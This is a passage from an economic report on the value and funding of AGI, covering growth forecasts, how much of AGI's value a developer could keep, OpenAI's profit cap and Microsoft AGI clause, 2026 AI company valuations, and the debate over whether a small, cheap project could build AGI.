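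The number of agents a given amount of computing power can support explains the most variation. The share of researchers who are AI agents also matters. Agent World pulls far ahead when that share is above 90 per cent, but gains much less when it is 10 to 50 per cent. This fits Benjamin Jones's result, although Sytsma uses a different method.

Sytsma assumes that 35 per cent of output always goes to ordinary capital and 65 per cent to labour, but in Agent World "labour" includes the agents. If the agents did ten times as much work as people, people would earn about 6 per cent of output. He also assumes that developers have made the agents safe, and he leaves out transition costs. Under these favourable assumptions, reaching Agent World a year sooner would be worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. For the United States that would be nearly $20 trillion, a strong incentive to hurry, though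 he stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

### Why forecasts differ so much

Shenk reports that forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. The table lists the models above alongside two forecasts of productivity growth that he compares, one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and one from the investment bank Goldman Sachs.

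| Forecast | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 to 0.2 | AI affects about 5% of output within ten years |
| OECD | about 0.5 | Regulation, liability and inertia slow adoption |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Firms invest and adapt, as they did with electricity |
| Sytsma's Agent World | 4 | AI can replace workers and researchers if there is enough computing power |
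| Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios | up to about 16 | Machines can do every task within 5 to 20 years |
| Bayesian Investor | about 28, by 2040 | Machines remove the weak links quickly |

Shenk describes the difference between Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent and Korinek's 18 per cent as 25-fold, but Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one, so the yearly difference is about 250-fold. The two economists disagree much less than this suggests, because Acemoglu estimates what AI will add by 2034, while Korinek estimates how fast an economy with AGI would grow. Acemoglu could accept Korinek's figure and still expect AI to add almost nothing by 2034.

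Shenk attributes the range of forecasts to disagreements about which tasks AI will be able to do, how quickly firms and governments will let it do them, and whether it can do research. The question of research separates moderate forecasts from explosive ones, because a technology can raise growth permanently only if it speeds up the discovery of new technologies. A technology that just makes production cheaper raises output once, and growth then returns to its old rate.

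Growth rates also depend heavily on timing. A tenfold rise in output requires growth of 26 per cent a year if it happens over 10 years, but less than 5 per cent if it takes 50. Two forecasters could therefore agree on AGI's eventual effect and still predict very different growth rates. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to arrive late because machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links.

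In Jones and Tonetti's cognitive-work example, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.3 to 0.75 turned an 18 per cent gain into a more than threefold rise in GDP, without any change in what AI could do.

### What interest rates and output show so far

Bond markets offer a way to check whether investors expect explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and this pushes interest rates up. In the standard model of saving, the interest rate after inflation is

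r = d + a × g

where d is how impatient people are, g is expected growth in consumption, and a measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If a is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate.

If investors were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 18 per cent eight years from now, the yield on a ten-year bond would have to rise by about 3.2 percentage points, because the bond would cover two years of fast growth. The IMF assumes a yield of about 4 per cent, perhaps half of which is inflation, and that is too low to be consistent with such certainty.

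The evidence from bond yields leaves room for doubt. If investors gave the same jump a 10 per cent chance, the yield would rise by only about 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from the effects of wars, government deficits and central banks. Longer bonds are a better test, because a 10 per cent chance of 18 per cent growth starting in ten years would add about 1.1 points to the yield on a 30-year bond. But if most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, the average saver might not expect to get richer, and interest rates might rise less than the model predicts. Bond investors could also be wrong about AI.

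AI's measured contribution to output is still small. Economists estimate that the US AI sector's output was about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the US economy, according to a summary of their paper in the newsletter Import AI. They also estimate that quality-adjusted AI output grew by about 2,600 per cent a year. Revenue rose far more slowly because the price of each unit of AI capability fell almost as fast as the quantity grew. One of the economists, Korinek, has since joined Anthropic, an AI developer.

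The authors worry that ordinary GDP statistics hide this growth and will leave governments unprepared. They may be right about the future, but for now the small GDP figure may be a fair measure of what AI contributes. When the economy is short of other things, 27 times as much of something is worth much less than 27 times the money. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of the services that make up less than 1 per cent of output would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. A large gain requires AI to take over more kinds of tasks, and measuring the computation used for the tasks it already does cannot show whether this is happening.

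The $250 billion also measures the size of the AI sector and is a poor guide to how much AI raises productivity in the rest of the economy. A law firm that uses AI to finish contracts faster would add to output in legal services. Such gains could take years to appear, and a firm that is still reorganising its work may look less productive for a while.

Shenk suggests watching wages and research for earlier signs. If AI were mastering hard tasks as well as easy ones, the gap in pay between jobs such as copywriting and nursing should shrink. In May 2026 he found no sign of this, and patents per US researcher had not started to rise faster either. The explosive forecasts would gain the most support if research results started to grow in line with spending on computing power instead of the number of scientists.

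## From value to funding: what a developer could keep and investors would pay

AGI could be worth quadrillions of dollars to the world and still be a poor investment if competition passed nearly all of that value on to customers. The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators have kept only about 2.2 per cent of the value they created.

### How much innovators keep

A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can hold its price steady and keep the savings, unless competition forces the price down. Nordhaus studied how much of the gains from technological progress in the United States went to profits and how much went to lower prices, using data on nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk, which economists call Schumpeterian profits after Joseph Schumpeter.

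In his model, how much innovators keep depends on the share of the gain they capture in the first year and on how fast their profits then shrink, as patents expire, competitors copy the idea and better products appear. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives his estimates as 7 per cent for the first-year share and 20 per cent a year for the shrinkage. Putting these into the present-value formula gives roughly

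capture share = a × (r − g) / (r − g + d)

where a is the first-year share, d the rate at which it shrinks, r the discount rate and g the growth of the gain. With r − g at about 9 per cent, the result is Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent. With r − g at 5 per cent, it is only 1.4 per cent, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to distant years, when the innovator has little left to collect.

The discount rate therefore matters much less to a developer than to the world. In the earlier example of a $57.5 trillion annual gain, reducing r − g from 5 to 3 per cent raised the total present value by two thirds, but it raises the part a developer would keep at Nordhaus's rates only from about $16 trillion to $17.5 trillion.

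The average of 2.2 per cent is consistent with what American companies earn, though it sounds very low for such an inventive economy. Over the 40 years before the study, non-financial corporations earned an average of 5.9 per cent a year after tax, close to their cost of capital. That leaves little room for large profits from innovation, and Nordhaus attributed only about 0.2 percentage points of the yearly return on capital to such profits.

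Nordhaus also used his estimate to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. He calculated that if the owners of computer, software and telecommunications companies could keep 90 per cent of the gains from a jump in productivity, their companies would be worth $6 trillion more, which is close to how much their value rose between 1995 and 2000. At his estimated rates, the increase should have been $400 billion. Investors may have been right about the technology, but the rise in value was 15 times what his estimates justified. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy Revised*, called this mistake the alchemist fallacy, because an alchemist who learned to make gold cheaply would soon find that its price had fallen.

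The share of value that companies keep varies widely between industries. Knowledge about weather forecasting is public, so forecasters can keep almost none of its value, while a drug company with a strong patent can keep a lot. Nordhaus thought information industries probably kept less than average, because competitors can enter them easily and information costs little to copy. AI software has both features, but training the best models takes far more money than starting a website did in 1999.

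### What could make AGI different

The formula shows how much depends on the strength and length of a developer's lead. These examples use an r − g of 5 per cent:

| Situation | First-year share | Shrinks each year by | Capture share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors copy AGI quickly | 7% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Nordhaus's averages | 7% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Strong start, ordinary imitation | 50% | 20% | 10% |
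| Lasting near-monopoly | 50% | 5% | 25% |

Several companies are close to the frontier, so rapid imitation is plausible. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, expects competition among several AGI companies to eliminate a substantial part of the potential profit, which a single company could keep. The developers would also have to divide the capture share in the table among themselves. If three companies reached AGI within months of each other and split the profits evenly, each would get a third of that share.

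Falling prices for a fixed capability would make imitation more damaging. Suppose an AI bookkeeper brings in $100 billion in its first year, its price then falls 3.5-fold each year, in line with Korinek's figures for costs, and customers keep buying the same amount. Revenue would be $29 billion in the second year and $8 billion in the third, and would total only $140 billion over all years. Revenue would stay level only if customers bought 3.5 times as much each year as the year before.

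So far, customers have bought enough to make revenue grow, as the earlier figures for the US AI sector show. AI companies also keep releasing better models, and they can charge more for these. But AGI might weaken this defence, because customers have little reason to pay extra for a better AI if the one they have already does the books as well as an expert. Companies would still be able to charge high prices for better models in work such as scientific research, where more ability may never stop being useful.

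Governments would want a share too. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, thinks AGI companies could be more exposed to nationalisation or special taxes than weapons manufacturers, because they would employ few people for their size, voters might blame them for mass unemployment, and their enormous profits would tempt politicians. The US government can also require companies to give its orders priority and, in extreme cases, control the price. Bostrom suggests selling shares widely, including to foreign governments, so that more people with power would have a reason to protect the companies' property.

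A lasting lead would let a developer keep more of the value, and AGI might extend that lead by speeding up the developer's own research. Governments could also create a monopoly on purpose. In one version of Bostrom's proposal, they help a single company by letting it buy its competitors and by restricting those competitors' access to advanced chips.

Scarce computing power could also keep profits high in the early years of AGI, since competitors who copied the method would lack the chips to run it widely. But those profits would go to whoever owned the chips or had the right to use them. A developer that rented its computers at market prices would pay most of the gain to its suppliers, while one that had signed long contracts at fixed prices before AGI arrived could keep it.

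A reasonable starting point is that a developer would keep 1 or 2 per cent of the value AGI creates, but nobody has good evidence about how far AGI would depart from the historical average. Fierce competition could cut that share to a tenth, and a lasting monopoly could raise it tenfold.

### When a budget pays

An investor who cares only about the expected return should spend an additional sum B if

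Δp × s × V > B

where Δp is how much the money raises the probability of success, s is the capture share and V is the present value of AGI. If V is $1,000 trillion and s is 2 per cent, success is worth $20 trillion to the developer. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point is then worth $200 billion.

| Change to the example | Largest budget that pays |
|---|---|
| None | $200 billion |
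| Value of $100 trillion | $20 billion |
| Capture share of 0.2% | $20 billion |
| Capture share of 10% | $1 trillion |
| Probability rises by 0.1 points | $20 billion |
| AGI arrives ten years later, discounted at 7% | $102 billion |

Because the inputs multiply, moderate errors in all of them produce a huge error in the budget. The right budget is $7.4 billion if the estimates of the value, the capture share and the rise in probability are each three times too high, and $5.4 trillion if each is three times too low.

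The simpler formula at the start of the report, p × s × V, uses the total probability of success, so it gives the right answer only if the project would have no chance without the money. Suppose a developer already has a 20 per cent chance of reaching AGI first, and another $500 billion would raise it to 21 per cent. The extra percentage point is worth 1 per cent of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, which is less than the developer would spend. The formula would value the spending at $4.2 trillion, because it multiplies $20 trillion by the full 21 per cent.

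The mistake becomes more expensive as budgets grow, because projects usually fund the best uses of money first. Suppose the first $10 billion gives a project a 10 per cent chance of success, the next $100 billion raises that to 15 per cent, and another $1 trillion raises it to 17 per cent. With $20 trillion at stake, the first two amounts are worth spending, but the last would add only $400 billion in expected value. Taken as a whole, the $1.11 trillion would still appear worthwhile, because a 17 per cent chance is worth $3.4 trillion.

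The same calculation can justify funding very small projects. If a $5 million project has a one-in-a-million chance of winning the $20 trillion, that chance is worth $20 million. Investors therefore have reason to fund small, unlikely projects as well as expensive ones, provided they can tell a one-in-a-million idea from a worthless one.

Funding can also add value by making success come sooner. For a developer with a 10 per cent chance of the $20 trillion, succeeding a year earlier is worth about $130 billion at a discount rate of 7 per cent. That could justify heavy spending even by someone who thought the developer's chance of success was fixed.

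Competition can make it rational for companies to spend far more than they would if they cooperated. Suppose exactly one of five equally matched developers will win the $20 trillion, and each one's chance equals its share of the total spending. An extra dollar then raises one company's chance by lowering the others'. In equilibrium, each would spend 16 per cent of the prize, or $3.2 trillion, for a total of $16 trillion. They would have the same chances if each spent a thousandth as much. No company has a budget near $3.2 trillion, so either companies expect a much smaller prize, they doubt that extra money improves their chances this much, or they cannot raise the money.

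### OpenAI's profit cap and the AGI clause

OpenAI's early investors accepted a limit on how much AGI could earn them. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced that it needed to invest billions of dollars in the following years and would raise the money through a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected the amount above the cap to be orders of magnitude larger than the investors' share if it succeeded.

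With a cap, the investor's calculation no longer depends on whether AGI is worth $100 trillion or $10,000 trillion. An investor who gets back 100 times the stake if the project succeeds, and nothing otherwise, breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of success, ignoring the wait. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, reports that Altman described the cap in 2021 as in the "single digits". With a cap of nine times the stake, an investor needs at least an 11 per cent chance of success to break even. Investors still put in money, so they either thought success was fairly likely or expected good returns from something less than AGI.

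Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so their contract needed a test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information about a 2023 agreement between the companies. Under that agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

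That is a poor definition of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion over several years from an excellent search engine, and a real AGI might earn nothing if competitors gave similar systems away. It makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft could lose its rights only after OpenAI was able to pay the early investors in full. The sum is also tiny compared with the value of AGI, at a two-hundredth of the $20 trillion in the example above and less than a thousandth of one year's world output.

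In October 2025 OpenAI became a more traditional for-profit corporation. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake worth about $135 billion and kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any AGI. An independent panel of experts would verify any claim to have reached AGI. Another Fortune article (2025) reports that critics objected that the change could send profits meant for charity to investors and employees instead. OpenAI's non-profit foundation responded to such concerns by pledging $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

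The test for AGI then lost most of its purpose. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison concludes from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. The news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the revenue share is 20 per cent.

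Under the new terms, Microsoft gets the same percentage of revenue whether or not OpenAI builds AGI. It can still profit from AGI as a shareholder, and ordinary shares have no limit on their return. OpenAI's later investors therefore have more to gain from a quadrillion-dollar success than its 2019 investors did.

### Are investors paying for AGI?

In 2019 OpenAI said it was working only on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return once it had created safe AGI. Anyone who invested on those terms was betting on a distant success. By contrast, today's leading developers have large and fast-growing sales.

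Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*, it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. About $17 billion of the 2026 revenue came in the third quarter, so investors valued Anthropic at roughly 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

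OpenAI's valuation is lower, but higher relative to its sales. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* describes a funding round in the same month. That valuation is about 31 times OpenAI's annual revenue, estimated from the third-quarter revenue of $10 billion in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI raises $15 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation*. Both articles rely on the broadcaster CNBC. OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue that quarter, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in shares paid to employees.

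Ordinary software sales could justify these prices without AGI if growth continued for a few years. Suppose investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, and in five years Anthropic keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit and is valued at 20 times that profit. It would then need revenue of about $470 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of the world output that the IMF projects for 2031. Its revenue would have to grow 47 per cent a year to reach that level, after rising thirteenfold in the past year. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's would have to grow 53 per cent a year. Companies of this size rarely grow that fast.

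A modest chance of AGI could also justify the same prices, even without any ordinary software business. If success were worth $20 trillion to its developer, a chance of about 9 per cent would be worth all of Anthropic's market value, before subtracting the cost of developing AGI. The total probability of success is the right number to use because a shareholder owns part of the company's whole future. We therefore cannot tell from share prices alone whether investors are paying for an ordinary software business or a chance of AGI. The prices do suggest some doubt about the most optimistic case, since anyone who gave Anthropic a 20 per cent chance of a $20 trillion success should value it at $4 trillion or more.

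Investors' recent behaviour suggests that they are paying for ordinary revenue. OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company lowered its target as people grew more worried about whether such large investments in AI infrastructure could last. An investor who expected a share of a quadrillion dollars would have little reason to turn down OpenAI over an 11 per cent difference in valuation. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investor quoted by Moran, thinks the market may be moving from paying for computing power "at any cost" to judging companies by what they achieve with it.

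Some investors can earn back part of their investment by selling computing power to AI developers. Amazon, which rents out computers, committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion. These investments can make sense even if the companies expect little profit from AGI itself, so the amount of money going into AI is a poor measure of belief in AGI.

Anthropic's spending plans are harder to explain by current sales. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts the company's commitments for computing power and infrastructure at about $895 billion, of which about $70 billion is due within 12 months. That $70 billion is about a year's revenue at the latest pace, so Anthropic could pay it if sales kept growing. Paying the rest would require a much larger business. If the whole sum were a bet on the $20 trillion prize, it would have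 to raise Anthropic's chance of winning by about 4.5 percentage points to break even. But many of the same computers will serve paying customers, so the bet on AGI costs much less than the full $895 billion.

Cheaper competitors could invalidate either calculation. Willison titled a post about DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". If customers switch to such models, the revenue that now pays for most of the computers could fall long before anyone builds AGI.

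### The most a project could spend

Forecasters have also tried to estimate the largest budget directly, without first estimating what AGI is worth. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She combined the computation that training might need with forecasts of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and willingness to spend. Her median date was 2052. She capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy's output, which would be about $326 billion for the United States in 2026.

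Spending is still far below that ceiling but could reach it sooner than the date of Cotra's forecast might suggest. Korinek puts the cost of the leading 2024 systems at nearly $1 billion each. If that cost doubled every year, it would reach the ceiling in a little over eight years; if it tripled, it would take just over five. Anthropic's $70 billion for the next 12 months is about 0.2 per cent of US output, and it has to pay for experiments and customers' use as well as training. Even if half of it went into a single training run, that run would cost only about a tenth of Cotra's ceiling. Her forecast may have been too late mainly because algorithms improved faster than she assumed, not because she misjudged spending.

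A spending ceiling based on today's economy could be too low if AI proves valuable before AGI arrives. A later report from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, allowed for a larger maximum budget than Cotra did. It estimated that AI able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Investors who had seen gains on that scale would probably pay more for the next system. The report's median date for AGI was ten years earlier than Cotra's, partly because of the higher spending and partly because it accounted for AI speeding up AI research.

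Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated how much computing the US government could buy if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and NASA received 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion, at the peak of the Apollo programme. They assumed that the government would spend at the higher rate for three years, that 80 per cent of the money would go on hardware, and that chips would give 30 per cent more performance per dollar each year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their capacity would provide about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

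Berg and Ho checked this against the growth of Nvidia's sales. If one project got nearly all the AI chips the United States was on course to buy, it would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Such a project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply that from gas power stations already planned for 2027.

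OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 funding round, the same as Berg and Ho's figure for a year of the Manhattan Project, although a company can spread the money from one round over several years. Bostrom warned in 2025 that leading developers might soon need hundreds of billions of dollars, which few private investors could supply. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public is one way around that limit.

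A government could justify a much larger budget than a company, because it doesn't need to make a profit. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output. If its citizens received that share of a $1,000 trillion gain, raising the probability of AGI by one percentage point would be worth $2.6 trillion to them, 13 times what it would be worth to a company that captured 2 per cent of the gain. But if private companies were likely to build AGI anyway, a government project might raise the probability very little, and its citizens would receive most of their gains without it.

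Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and they did not predict that such a project would happen. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and one very large buyer could push up chip prices. A larger budget also cannot remove every delay, because developers usually test a method at smaller scales before they risk a huge training run on it, and some of those tests must be done in sequence.

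## The argument that a small budget cannot reach AGI

A developer that can spend $100 billion on AGI does not thereby stop a poorer one from building it. Anyone who thinks small projects are hopeless needs a further reason, and people have offered four:

- AGI takes more computing power than a small project can buy.
- Intelligence has too many parts for a small team to build them all.
- Anything so valuable attracts rich rivals, who will reach every step first.
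- Investors would already be funding a project that was close to success.

Only the claims about computing power and parts could show that a small project cannot reach AGI at all. The claim about rivals is about who reaches it first, and the claim about investors is mainly about how close anyone is to AGI.

### The cost of computing power

OpenAI's founders did not at first think that AGI would cost billions. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) recounts that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, planned to raise $100 million when they started in 2015. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that they could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than the people who had the ideas.

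Work on a program that played the video game Dota 2 shifted the emphasis to large experiments. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. He wrote that a large cluster had once let a company run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university lab could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to link hundreds of processors and run an experiment 100 times as large as a single machine could handle. He estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had grown 10- to 100-fold.

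The cost argument assumes that AGI requires experiments above a certain size, that the computers for those experiments cost billions of dollars, and that a small project can neither buy nor borrow them. Sutskever compared AI to physics, where cleverness cannot make up for a particle accelerator that is too small.

Sutskever's emails support the first premise better than the second. In July 2017 he wrote that people could ultimately build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware", which sets an upper limit on the cost, but the argument needs a lower limit. OpenAI's figure of billions of dollars a year comes from its 2024 account of the period, which it published while defending its change to a for-profit structure against a lawsuit by Musk. Sutskever's immediate request was for 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. In the same email he forecast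 that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, so his estimate of the cost of AGI deserves a wide margin of error.

Small projects also have to pay researchers. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email from the day OpenAI launched, in which Altman said he had heard that Google's AI lab DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook and joined OpenAI anyway. A project with an attractive mission can therefore hire some people for much less than its rivals would pay, though Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was still losing others over pay.

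Musk put the argument most bluntly on 26 December 2018, ten months after he left OpenAI's board. He gave OpenAI a 0 per cent chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." His figure was for what OpenAI needed to stay relevant, which depended on what Google was doing, while Sutskever's estimate was of what AGI itself would take.

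The usual counterexample is the human brain, which shows that no law of physics makes general intelligence expensive to run. The brain uses about 20 watts, so 20 years of growing up and learning take roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $350 at 10 cents each. The 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho's imagined government project would use could power 370 million brains.

The brain shows that a cheap design for intelligence exists, but the research needed to find one could still be expensive. Every child starts with a design that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, and nobody knows how to copy it. Today's chips may also need far more energy than neurons to do the same work.

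Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who leads the OpenCog project, thought he already had a design for AGI. In 2010 he argued that 33 people could build an "AGI toddler" in about five years for $25 million, or for as little as $10 million outside the United States. The larger budget provided $5 million a year, with $4.3 million for salaries and only about $700,000 for computers and an office, because he expected existing hardware to be enough. Sutskever's upper limit for hardware alone was 400 times Goertzel's whole budget. Their main disagreement was that Goertzel thought he needed programmers to finish a design he had been refining since 1996, while Sutskever thought he needed computers to discover the right algorithms.

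OpenCog has not produced human-level AI since. That counts against Goertzel's design and his confidence in it, but not against every cheap design. His budget also covered the work only up to a toddler-level mind, and he was guessing that the step from there to an adult mind would be short.

A project can also have more resources than its cash alone could buy. In 2016 Microsoft proposed terms under which OpenAI would get $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, partly in return for advice on Microsoft's cloud service. Costs also fall over time, so the argument supports only the claim that a small project cannot reach AGI at a given date, by a method that depends on very large experiments, unless someone lends it the machines.

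### Too many parts for a small team

Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, gave a different reason in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 blog post. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, quotes him as saying that he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. In his view, success depended on getting many details right. To be much better at learning in general, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team.

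Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technologies whom Tomasik also quotes, reached a similar conclusion by considering the growth of knowledge. As a field grows, its members have to specialise, so a project that needs many specialities has a minimum size. A small group that hires the experts it lacks will no longer be small.

Suppose AGI needs 300 separate skills and each takes five person-years to build. The total is 1,500 person-years, or 50 years for a team of 30. But if a single learning method supplied 270 of the skills, the other 30 would take the same team only five years, plus however long it took to find the method. The argument therefore depends on how much of intelligence a single method can supply.

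Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI who debated Hanson in 2008, thinks most of it does. His main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Evolution adds genes slowly, so relatively few genetic changes can separate the two species, yet humans became able to do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics all at once. Nothing in our ancestors' lives selected for those skills, but minds good at chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could learn them too.

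The brain's structure gives some support to both sides. Tomasik notes that blind people can use the visual cortex to process sound, which suggests that much of the cortex uses a common learning method. But other parts of the brain seem specialised, such as the amygdala for fear. He adds that human abilities depend on culture, which people built over thousands of years by trial and error. A person who grew up alone would not discover general relativity, and perhaps a newly built AGI would not either.

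By 2021, AI had moved closer to what Yudkowsky expected. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that learned to do many kinds of writing from one training process, without engineers building a separate part for each. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's expectation that each domain would need its own methods had been refuted.

A general learning method solves one problem for small teams but creates another, because it gets its many skills from enormous quantities of data, and processing the data takes computing power. Thirty people may be enough to write the software, but they may not be able to pay for the training. So the objection about parts, which seemed to be about the number of staff, has largely become the objection about cost. It also never quite showed that a small team must fail. Sandberg's conclusion was about being first. He concluded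 that a small group would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else in all areas.

### Rich rivals who get there first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2018) asked whether AGI would come from a breakthrough in a small group or from growth spread across many developers. His subject was how suddenly AGI would change the world, not what it would cost, but his reasoning bears directly on small projects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in the dispute with Yudkowsky.

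Christiano starts from the premise that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. A slightly worse AGI would still be extremely valuable, so someone will build it first to profit from it. He argues that if a developer can raise a sum X to train an AGI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend X/2 on an AGI that would merely transform the world.

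Suppose X is $10 billion. Six months before AGI, somebody would have spent $5 billion. If the same reasoning held at every earlier step, $2.5 billion would have bought the best system a year before AGI, and about $5 million would have been enough five and a half years before. A small project could have led the field at that stage. By the time of AGI, it would be competing with firms that had spent years earning money from each improvement and reinvesting it in the next.

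In the 2021 exchange, Christiano said he expected fewer surprises as spending rose, because it is easier to improve something on which people have spent little. He attributed the sudden success of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo to a large lab entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the standard. He argued that once an industry has invested trillions, its leading projects have already found the easy improvements. He would be surprised if research produced something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success. A $5 million project that won the $20 trillion prize used earlier would return four million times its cost.

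Yudkowsky replied that an almost-complete invention can be worth almost nothing. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and their number grows only if the multiplication factor is above 1. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 divides the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. If AI that improves itself has a similar threshold, a system just below it might earn too little to alert the rich rivals. He also pointed out that in the year before Bitcoin appeared, nobody had built a version with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

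Examples like Bitcoin show that such jumps happen but not how often, since people remember the inventions that surprised them. Christiano replied that if important AI systems could appear out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear that way too. Yudkowsky thought regulation would prevent many such products. For example, a company might design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it. The first AGI could therefore be a research prototype with no profitable predecessor.

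His other objection was that markets overlook valuable ideas. The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secret" for a truth that people could know but few do. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's picture leaves no room for secrets about how to build AGI, because in it everyone who matters knows the route, knows what it is worth and is already investing in it. He contrasted this with Covid-19, when the world had no vaccine factories waiting even though their value in a pandemic was easy to foresee.

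Christiano's own investments are a small example of how slowly competition can work. He believed the chipmaker Nvidia sold its processors at about ten times their cost, and he expected competitors to erode that margin. He had made the same bet the previous year and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent while Nvidia rose 70 per cent. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder with Nvidia. Competition was slow even though Nvidia's profit was public and its potential competitors were among the richest companies in the world.

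AI investment has since come much closer to Christiano's forecast than to Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected spending to grow from about $10 billion a year on AI research to trillions. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled out such a boom, because he doubted that AI could earn enough while regulation held it back. Anthropic alone has since committed about $895 billion to computing power and infrastructure. Many well-funded competitors now pursue the main approach to AGI, but we can infer little from this about approaches they have ignored.

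Even if Yudkowsky is right about secrets, a project that surprises everyone may still need a lot of money. In one of his examples, a developer spends $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. The AlphaGo team, another of his examples, had only about 15 people by his estimate, but it used Google's specialised chips.

### When more money decides the race

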